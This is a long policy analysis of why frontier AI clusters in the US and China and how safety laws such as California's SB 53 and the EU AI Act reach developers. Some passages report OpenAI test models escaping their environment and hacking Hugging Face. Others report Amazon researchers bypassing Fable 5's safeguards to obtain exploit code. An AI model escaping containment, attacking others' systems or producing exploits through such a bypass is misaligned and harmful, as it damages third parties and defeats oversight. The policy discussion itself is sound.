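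China built strong developers under binding rules, and its case also shows that counting laws can be a misleading way to measure regulation. According to Stanford HAI, the United States passed 25 AI-related national laws from 2016 to 2025, more than any other G20 country, while Japan and France passed ten each and China passed one. These totals could make regulation appear to help AI development because they leave out the administrative measures China mostly uses to regulate AI and include many narrow American laws, such as a ban on publishing intimate deepfakes.

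The Emirates have state money that the table leaves out, and they can build data centres quickly, but they lack chips and people at home. In 2023 a government institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the best open-weight models, but trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The country has only about 3,100 AI authors and inventors. Epoch AI reports that the Emirati company G42 will build the planned 5-gigawatt campus and operate it with American companies, and that OpenAI will use one gigawatt. So even if the campus opens on time, much of the work there will serve American developers. The Iranian military has publicly threatened the OpenAI site, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

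Canada had a head start in research. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that led much of the field to adopt neural networks. Google bought their three-person company the next year. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, moved to California and later helped found OpenAI. Canada had the talent, easy visas and no binding AI law, but it couldn't offer the researchers what Google could.

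### What DeepMind and Mistral had to import

DeepMind and Mistral both became important developers in countries that lacked some of what California has, so their histories show which missing inputs a company can bring in from abroad.

DeepMind had the people it needed in London. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at University College London, and the company hired from British and other European universities. It had raised early money from American and Asian investors. But in 2014 it lacked a backer willing to fund years of research with little revenue, and enough compute to do that research at scale. Google provided the money and the compute when it bought the company for a reported £400 million.

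The sums that followed were far larger. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and that year its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion of the company's debt. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it ran on chips that Google had designed. A best guess published by Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's compute at slightly under half, though Epoch's separate figures on chip users imply a third.

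Regulation can't explain the sale, which came before both the GDPR and the AI Act. The laboratory stayed in London after the GDPR took effect there. Britain kept the researchers, but control of the company and most of the profit from its work went to California.

Mistral also had founders whom American companies had trained in France. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind in Paris, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked at Meta's laboratory there, where they helped develop the first Llama model. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, before it had released a model, in a round led by the American venture firm Lightspeed. Another American firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led the next large round that December.

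Mistral also had to find compute elsewhere. It thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, for help with its first model. Its later funding included an investment from the Dutch company ASML and the bank loan for a data centre near Paris. Epoch AI also lists a 1-gigawatt campus planned in France for 2028, with Emirati funding and Mistral as a user.

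In both cases money and compute were brought to the researchers, which suggests that these inputs are easier to move than an experienced team. But DeepMind gave up its independence to gain access to one of the world's largest stocks of compute. Mistral stayed independent with far less compute, and its models remain well behind the best American and Chinese ones.

Two successful companies are a biased sample, because companies that failed or never started are not well known. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, Germany, announced more than $500 million in funding in November 2023, but within a year had stopped trying to compete with the largest general-purpose models. A fair test would need many such cases, including founders who left Europe before registering a company.

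### Why a lead lasts

Canada's loss of Sutskever illustrates agglomeration, the gain a company gets from being near other companies, investors and skilled staff. The economist Alfred Marshall described the main reasons for this gain in 1890. Employers can find people with rare skills, specialised suppliers set up nearby, and know-how passes between companies as people change jobs and talk.

A new frontier AI laboratory in San Francisco can recruit someone who has already run a large training job, and its investors can ask that person's former colleagues for an opinion. Researchers there can also join a risky start-up more easily, because if it fails they can find another job without moving house.

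Companies choose good locations, so a productive cluster doesn't by itself prove that being close together helps. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti addressed this in *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (2010) by comparing American counties that won a large new factory with counties that narrowly lost it. Five years later, the factories already in the winning counties were about 12% more productive than those in the losing counties. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), Moretti found that inventors produce more and better patents after moving to a city with more people in their field. Neither study covers AI laboratories, but inventors are a fairly close comparison.

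Agglomeration can produce path dependence, in which an early lead persists after its original cause has gone. Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin give an example in *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012). Many towns in the American South began beside rapids, where traders had to unload their boats and carry the goods overland. Traders haven't needed to do this for more than a century, but the cities remain because people and businesses had already gathered there.

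Silicon Valley's early history also depended partly on chance. William Shockley, who had helped invent the transistor, set up his company there in 1956, partly to be near his mother in Palo Alto. Eight of his staff left the following year to start Fairchild Semiconductor, and former Fairchild employees later founded Intel and many other companies.

If frontier AI works the same way, Europe would not gain an industry like the one America has in 2026 by copying the American pension rule of 1979, and the United States would not lose its lead soon after one of the original causes disappeared. A second cluster can still form, as one has in China. Stanford HAI counts 26 notable models from Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2014, the same number as from Stanford, and the developer Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. China probably benefited from a large home market that American developers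 don't serve, whereas European founders had to compete with American companies for customers and staff from the beginning.

### Why the causes multiply

A frontier developer needs money, people and compute at the same time, and a surplus of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), Michael Kremer described this kind of production, where one bad part can ruin a product even if every other part is excellent. The paper is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

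If the effects of the inputs multiply, improving one of them raises output more when the others are already strong. A country with half the American level of four inputs (capital, freedom to fail, foreign talent and compute) would have ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%, of American output. Bringing one input up to the American level would double that to about 12%, a gain of 6 percentage points. If the other three were already at the American level, the same reform would raise output from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points.

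This is why it makes little sense to argue over what share of Europe's lag each cause explains. Zarsky could be right that privacy law matters a great deal, and Bradford could also be right that removing it alone would achieve little. A failed reform is hard to interpret for the same reason. If Germany made dismissals cheap and no frontier developer appeared, the cost of failure might still have been one of the obstacles.

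The inputs can partly replace each other. DeepSeek made up for weaker chips with careful engineering, and Mistral rented compute it couldn't afford to build. The inputs therefore don't strictly multiply, but they come closer to multiplying than to adding, because the Emirates' money and electricity can't produce a leading model by themselves.

### Ranking the causes

The table below ranks the causes by how strong the evidence is that each helps explain where frontier AI is now built. The last two columns show how the order changes when the comparison is narrower.

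| | All nine countries | US and China only | US and EU only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk capital | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compute | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Openness to foreign talent | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost of failure | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Binding AI rules | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Capital ranks first because OpenAI, DeepMind and DeepSeek each had a backer that could afford to lose a lot of money, although only OpenAI's was a typical outside investor. The American advantage in risk capital is also much older than frontier AI. Compute ranks second because it explains much of the present gap between countries but little about how the lead began.

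Visa lotteries provide the best natural experiments, and they test the effect of foreign talent, but they come from other industries, and China reached second place mostly with researchers it had trained itself. The evidence on dismissal costs consists mainly of national averages, and Switzerland doesn't fit the pattern. Binding AI rules come last because the lead is older than the rules and China built strong developers under such rules. If the category included privacy law, it would rank above the cost of failure, because studies of the GDPR better separate cause from coincidence.

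Binding rules rank last as an explanation for where frontier AI has been built so far. Few countries have had such rules for long, so they could hardly have had much effect on where the industry grew. Stricter rules could have a larger effect in future.

The top and bottom of the ranking are fairly secure, but the order in the middle could easily be wrong. Even if each of the five causes were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and nine countries can cover at most nine of them. France and Germany share so much law that they are almost the same case. Only the United States and China have developers near the frontier, so the ranking depends heavily on China alone.

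When only the United States and China are compared, compute ranks first among the explanations. China's largest companies have money and researchers but can't freely buy the best chips. Capital still matters, partly because sales pay for research, and Epoch AI reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Binding rules rank one place higher in this comparison because China has stricter rules and is also behind, and comparing two countries can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the chip shortage.

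When the comparison is limited to the United States and the EU, the cost of failure rises to second among the explanations. Dismissals cost several times as much in France and Germany as in America, and Switzerland, which fits this explanation poorly, is outside the EU. Compute falls in the ranking because European companies can buy American chips, although they wait longer for power. AI rules stay last only because they came after the gap in output had opened. Without those dates, strict rules would seem to go with low output, which may be why people who blame regulation so often choose this comparison. Japan and Canada weaken that apparent link, since neither has binding rules like the EU's and neither produces more frontier models than France.

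## Working out whom a safety rule reaches

Binding rules explain little about where frontier AI has been built so far, but a new rule could still lead a developer to move if moving would free it from the rule. Whether it would depends on what triggers the rule. A market-access rule applies to anyone who offers a model in a territory, wherever they built it, while a place-of-development rule applies to work done inside the territory, whoever the customers are. Governments can also attach duties to a company's nationality or to the chips it uses.

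### Four triggers

| What triggers the duty | Does moving the legal seat end it? | Does moving the staff end it? | Does moving the compute end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a model in the territory | No | No | No |
| Developing a model there | No | Yes, if the rule goes by where people work | Yes, if the rule goes by where the chips run |
| The company's nationality | Usually | No | No |
| Use of controlled chips | No | No | Only if the developer switches to other chips |

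Under a market-access rule, a developer in Singapore that sells to customers in Paris has the same duties as one based in Paris. It can escape those duties only by giving up its customers there.

Rules based on where a model is developed are harder to draft because a team in San Francisco can train a model on chips in Texas. If the rule covers only the data centre, the team can avoid it by renting chips in another country, without moving. If it covers the people who design and run the training, the developer would have to move them abroad to avoid it, wherever the chips are. A government that wants to prevent both kinds of avoidance has to cover the data centre and the people.

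A company can change its nationality, by moving its legal seat, more easily than its staff can change theirs. Since October 2022, American export controls have barred American citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence, even if they live there. Lawmakers can also define a company's nationality by ownership. Under the chip rule of November 2026, a customer's nationality depends on its parent company as well as its headquarters, so a company can't avoid the rule by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

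The fourth trigger works because the United States claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, including nearly everything Nvidia sells. The Biden administration attached safety conditions of this kind to its chip quotas, which no company ever had to obey. Some foreign data centres would have had to meet security standards, and companies would have needed a licence to send the files of the most powerful closed models to many countries. A developer could escape such conditions by using Huawei's chips, but these are scarce.

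### What the four main laws require

The EU and three American states have passed the main Western laws on frontier models. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Models covered | Main duties for the largest developers | Deadline for reporting an incident | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
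| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Modelled on the other two states | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 |

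An operation is a single calculation during training. In about a month, 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁵.

These thresholds exempt some serious competitors. DeepSeek V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, judging by its size and the amount of text it learned from. That is a third of the EU's threshold, although the European Commission can also designate models below it. The American laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. Mistral's annual revenue was $400 million in early 2026, so it would have escaped most of these duties even if it had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. A rule can therefore cause some leakage inside the territory it covers, because the leading American companies carry duties that a smaller foreign rival doesn't.

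Penalties differ widely. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $25 billion, the maximum is $750 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are a market-access rule. They apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a company outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If Mistral moved to San Francisco and kept its European customers, its duties under the Act would stay the same.

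The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. An American developer can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without any obligations under the Act, provided it does not make the model or any product built on it available in the EU.

SB 53 covers more of what a company does with a model internally. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it. Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

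It is less clear whether these duties would still apply if a developer left California. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such clause, and Californian courts generally presume that state laws don't cover conduct entirely outside the state. A developer that left but kept its Californian customers would probably still have to publish a report on each new model, because that duty arises when the model is released. The state would find it harder to demand summaries of internal risks from a company with no staff or computers in California.

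Leaving California would do little to reduce a developer's obligations anyway. From January 2027 it would have to give New York most of the same information as long as it had customers there, even if it moved to Texas or London. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, since developers release their models nationwide. The strictest state then determines what developers must do under each duty. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, and a developer can't sensibly have its safety framework audited for Illinois alone.

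Congress could replace all three laws with a federal one. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that federal law adopt recent and pending state rules, an approach Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The draft Great American AI Act would also override state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but judges it harmful as written because the override is so sweeping. A federal law would end any advantage from moving between states, but it would change the position of a developer considering a move abroad only if it used a different trigger.

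### The attempt to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model's deception of its own developer, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

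On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to watch these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, but its request suggests that it did not expect a somewhat stricter version to make California unworkable. It also wanted incidents defined narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

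OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended, and California had not amended SB 53 by 7 December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors that year, but neither requires developers to use one, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) explains. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend changes.

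Their proposals, published on 18 November, go well beyond what OpenAI requested. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards, independent testing at every stage from training onwards, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

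Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for the new laws before they pass (Wolffe, *Newsom plans executive order to speed up AI safety laws*, 2026). Xavier Becerra, who was elected to succeed him, has promised independent verification and "real shutdown authority". On 7 December, lawmakers introduced their bills, which include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

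### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow one large market's rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate product for each market. Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions, and set out five conditions for it in a 2020 book of the same name:

- The market is too big for companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
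- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise following them worldwide would change nothing.
- They apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers. Investors can move their money out of reach of a financial rule, but 450 million Europeans will not move to escape a product rule.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to run separate versions.

The last condition decides how far the effect extends to frontier AI. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the EU has also tested the model it sells in America, and protecting the model's files from theft likewise covers both markets. Training a second version with less care for other markets would cost far more than it saved. But a developer can easily vary release dates, filters and features by country. Americans may therefore get a better-tested model because of EU rules without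 getting the same safeguards on its use.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that Europe will set the world's digital rules. His *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* reviews Bradford's later book *Digital Empires*, which predicts that the EU's approach, based on individual rights, will become the main alternative to China's state control. Huq expects governments' rules to converge only a little, and mostly on less important questions, because the United States and China increasingly treat digital technology as a strategic asset. Colorado's 2024 AI law resembles the AI Act, but he attributes such similarities to governments choosing common solutions, not to European dominance.

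If Huq is right, frontier safety is among the subjects on which governments are least likely to copy EU rules. His argument is weaker against the kind of Brussels effect that doesn't require foreign governments to act. OpenAI can decide to run one set of tests for all its customers whatever the American government thinks of the AI Act. The American government could still weaken this effect by pressing the EU not to enforce the Act against American companies, since the effect depends on enforcement.

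A developer can also keep a model out of the territory, which ends a market-access duty without moving any employees. This pays only if complying would cost more than the developer earns there. A company with revenue of $25 billion that made a fifth of its sales in the EU would give up $5 billion a year by withdrawing. A short delay costs much less, so developers are more likely to release late than to withdraw.

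Withholding a model from the EU is less useful to a developer that releases the model's files, because anyone can copy them into Europe. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the model developer's duties if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. The Commission can act against that company but can't recall every copy of the model.

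### Limits on training itself

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks what they say. Duties like these can apply wherever a model is built, because a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels can read a test report about a model trained in Texas and can demand one from any company that wants customers in its jurisdiction.

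A limit on training is different because the training may take place entirely outside the regulator's territory. The EU can't inspect a data centre in Tennessee or order its operator to stop. A government's limit binds directly only if the researchers or the data centre are in its territory, or if it controls the supply of chips.

One of the bills introduced in California on 7 December would impose such a limit. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta propose to cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, and developers would have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification.

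If the cap were 10%, a Californian developer with a million H100-equivalents could use 100,000 of them for this work, while a foreign rival with 300,000 and no cap could use them all. The Californian developer would be at a disadvantage however good its access to capital and staff, and it could regain the lost capacity by moving the restricted research out of the state. SB 53 as it stands creates no comparable incentive. Whether the proposed cap would create one depends on the bill's final wording, since a cap on a company's worldwide computing power would be harder to escape than a cap on work done in California.

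A government can try to extend a training limit beyond its borders by banning the sale of models that break it. The US Supreme Court allowed a similar sales ban in 2023, when it let California prohibit the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. The AI Act already does something similar for copyright. It requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and its preamble applies this to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained.

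A sales ban takes away part of the reward for breaking a training limit, but it can't prevent the training. This matters most when the danger comes before any sale. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so a European ban on selling them would have come too late. A sales ban also requires proof of how a company trained its model, which is harder to get than test results for the finished product.

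Only the American government can attach a training limit to most of the world's advanced chips. It could make compliance a condition of every export licence, so a developer that moved a data centre from Texas to Abu Dhabi would still have to comply. Smuggled chips and those already sold abroad would be harder to cover.

### What an international agreement would change

If several countries adopt the same rule, a developer can't escape it by moving from one to another, but the effect on leakage depends on which countries join. If Britain, France and Canada agreed on a training limit, it wouldn't bind any Chinese developer, and developers in those three countries would fall further behind. An agreement between the United States and China would matter far more, because about 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in those two countries. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying,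 such as inspecting large data centres.

Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is the current attempt at a broad agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

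The compact's disclosure and checks are closer to the duties in SB 53 and the Illinois law than to a limit on training. If governments wrote them into national law with common definitions, a developer could use one audit in many countries, and companies that now have no such duties at home would have to meet them. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force, so signing the compact would not by itself create a binding safety rule.

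A G20 compact would cover the United States, China and the EU, where almost all frontier developers are based. It would not cover the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member but plans one of the world's largest AI campuses. If the compact only required disclosure, this gap would hardly matter, because a developer in Abu Dhabi would still have to report in any member country where it sold its models. If the G20 ever agreed to limit training, the Emirates would be an obvious place to avoid the limit, unless the United States also made the limit a condition of its chip exports.

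## Checking what companies did when governments restricted them

In theory, a company can escape a market-access rule only by giving up customers, and a place-of-development rule only by moving people or machines. Few governments have restricted a frontier developer, so this section starts with three other industries where researchers have measured what happened after governments imposed restrictions.

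### Tokens, stem cells and polluting factories

In a token sale, also called an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens over the internet. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that tokens sold by a project called the DAO were securities. Its reasoning applied to many other tokens, whose sellers now had to register their sales or risk enforcement. In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) counted token sales in eight regions of the world from 2014 to 2021. After the announcement, Europe gained about 14 more sales a month than the other regions did on average.

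Token sales are among the easiest businesses to move. A seller needed some code, a website and a registered company. Buyers could come from almost anywhere, and the sale hardly involved local banks or brokers. Switzerland offered early guidance on which tokens it would regulate, and Malta and Gibraltar wrote laws to attract sellers. American securities law still covered sales to Americans, so a seller who wanted to avoid legal risk also had to turn American buyers away, but there were many buyers elsewhere.

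The figure of 14 exaggerates how much business moved. Europe already had 43% of all token sales before July 2017, so a worldwide boom would add more sales there than in an average region. European sales rose from 2.6 a month to 18.7. Had they grown only as fast as sales elsewhere, they would have reached about 14.1, so the American announcement could account for between four and five sales a month. Tests of proportional growth also show a European gain. But if many American sellers had left, North America should have lost ground to the other regions, and it did not. Sharma and colleagues make no strong claim about cause. They located each sale mainly by where the seller had registered its company, so some of the shift may come from teams that registered abroad without moving.

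Stem cell research is closer to AI because it depends on rare skills. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern studied the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), using citations to track how American and foreign scientists built on the field's early work. They found that American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, led by elite American universities and by Americans working with foreign partners.

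At least one prominent scientist, Roger Pedersen, did leave. He moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001, partly because Britain offered public money for the work. Most scientists stayed because the rule restricted only federal money and they could continue with other funds. In 2004 Californian voters approved $3 billion for the field. Established laboratories found non-federal money more easily than young ones. The United States therefore lost research for a few years without losing many of its researchers, which is closer to leakage than to relocation. A ban on the research itself would have given them a much stronger reason to leave.

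Environmental rules have the longest record. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed it in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They found that strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and new plants in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The effects are small compared with those of transport costs, nearby customers, skilled workers and money already sunk in a plant.

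Many of the dirtiest industries are among the hardest to move. Cement, for example, is heavy and cheap, so factories have to be fairly close to their customers. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found that American pollution-control costs increased imports more in industries that could move easily. An average across all industries hides this difference. An average across AI companies could do the same, because a company that builds products on other developers' models is much more mobile than one with its own data centres.

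### Threats to leave Europe and California

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. OpenAI had no office there at the time, so he was threatening to withdraw a product rather than relocate. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

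OpenAI then expanded in the EU. It announced a Dublin office that September and later opened others, including in Paris and Munich. In July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But the Act had also changed. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final text did not treat them that way. OpenAI could evidently operate under the law that passed, but it is impossible to know whether it would have withdrawn under a harsher one.

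On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI quickly blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

In California, OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill the next month, so the prediction was never tested. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, gave a milder warning that SB 53 would discourage new founders. SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

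OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. xAI is a partial exception, because in February 2026 Elon Musk merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas. But Musk had supported SB 1047, and when he announced SpaceX's move in 2024, he blamed a California law about what schools tell parents about their children's gender identity.

Much of the developers' compute was outside California before SB 53. Construction of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024, more than a year before the governor signed the law. New data centres in Texas are therefore poor evidence that the law drove anything away.

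OpenAI's most serious reported discussion of leaving California was about its corporate restructuring, not safety rules. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving as a last resort if state officials blocked the restructuring. OpenAI denied having plans to leave. California's attorney general had unusual power over the plan because a non-profit controlled the company and he oversees charitable assets in the state. In October he allowed a revised version and announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in California.

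These cases suggest that threats to leave are a poor guide to what companies do. A company risks very little by threatening to leave before a law passes, and the threat can succeed by getting lawmakers to weaken the law. But the departures that SB 53's opponents feared could take longer than a year, particularly if the law mainly affects people who have not yet started a company.

### Manus moves to Singapore

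Manus, a start-up founded in China, did move. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as researching a market or building a website. The agent runs on models from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude, so Manus is not a frontier developer and had no large training clusters to leave behind.

In spring 2025 the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. US rules in force since January 2025 banned some investments in Chinese AI companies and required investors to report others. Semafor reported that the US Treasury was asking whether the rules covered the deal.

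Manus then closed its Chinese offices, dismissed employees and moved to Singapore. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, re-incorporated there, which let it get round the American investment restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Chinese press reports say that Manus had about 120 staff in China and that roughly 40 of them, mostly engineers, went to Singapore, so even this small and mobile company took only about a third of its Chinese staff.

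At the end of December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Meta complied in stages. It barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems at the beginning of June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus cancelled the sale and resumed independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Manus also said it would delete user data generated after 29 December 2025 to comply with regulators.

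The move happened because American venture capital made it attractive to stop being a Chinese company, and American investment rules made it almost necessary. China's approval process for AI models does not appear in these accounts. The rules that mattered applied according to a company's nationality, and a company can avoid rules of that kind by changing its legal seat.

Moving to Singapore did not free Manus from Chinese control. Its founders were Chinese and had developed the technology in China. Meta also risked losing business from China, which brought it about $18 billion in reported revenue in 2024, mostly from advertisers seeking customers abroad. China could probably enforce its order through Meta and the founders, even without authority over a Singaporean company. The changes Manus made satisfied American investors but not the Chinese government, and its owners lost a sale worth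 more than $2 billion because of the order.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic came under pressure from the US government twice in 2026. On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk to national security. Rosen (2026), who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, writes that no American company had received this designation before. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

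The designation was close to the opposite of a safety rule, since the government was punishing a company for keeping limits on its product. It is still a test of how much a developer will tolerate before it leaves. The designation restricts how other military suppliers can work with Anthropic. In its court challenge, Anthropic said this could cost it several billion dollars. Its revenue was then running at about $19 billion a year.

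European politicians saw a chance to attract Anthropic. Matthias Mieves, a member of the German parliament, proposed offering it a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, with money from European pension funds and a promise of government partnerships. Deutsche Welle's *AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026) reports that Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, would have welcomed the company but thought the plan unrealistic. Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's main investors, and it was tied into American cloud services and capital markets, so moving could endanger its contracts and its access to cash. Abbou suggested a joint laboratory in Europe instead.

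British officials worked on proposals for Anthropic to have a larger London office and a second stock market listing, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. AI News reported that Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain. In April, the company announced new London offices with room for 800.

*Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) suggests the expansion could be a "political signal" to Washington. It could equally be ordinary growth, since the company was hiring quickly and already called London one of its most important centres outside the United States. Either way, Anthropic was adding people abroad rather than moving its American staff.

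Anthropic also fought the designation in the United States. By the time Britain approached the company, a court had temporarily blocked the designation and the Pentagon had appealed, according to AI News.

### The June 2026 access order

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access to both by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees.

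The order singled out foreigners, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, Americans included. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the full shutdown on the day of the order, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also reported that all customers had lost access. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) mistakenly described the shutdown as applying only outside the United States.

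The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and staff and compute for testing and joint research.

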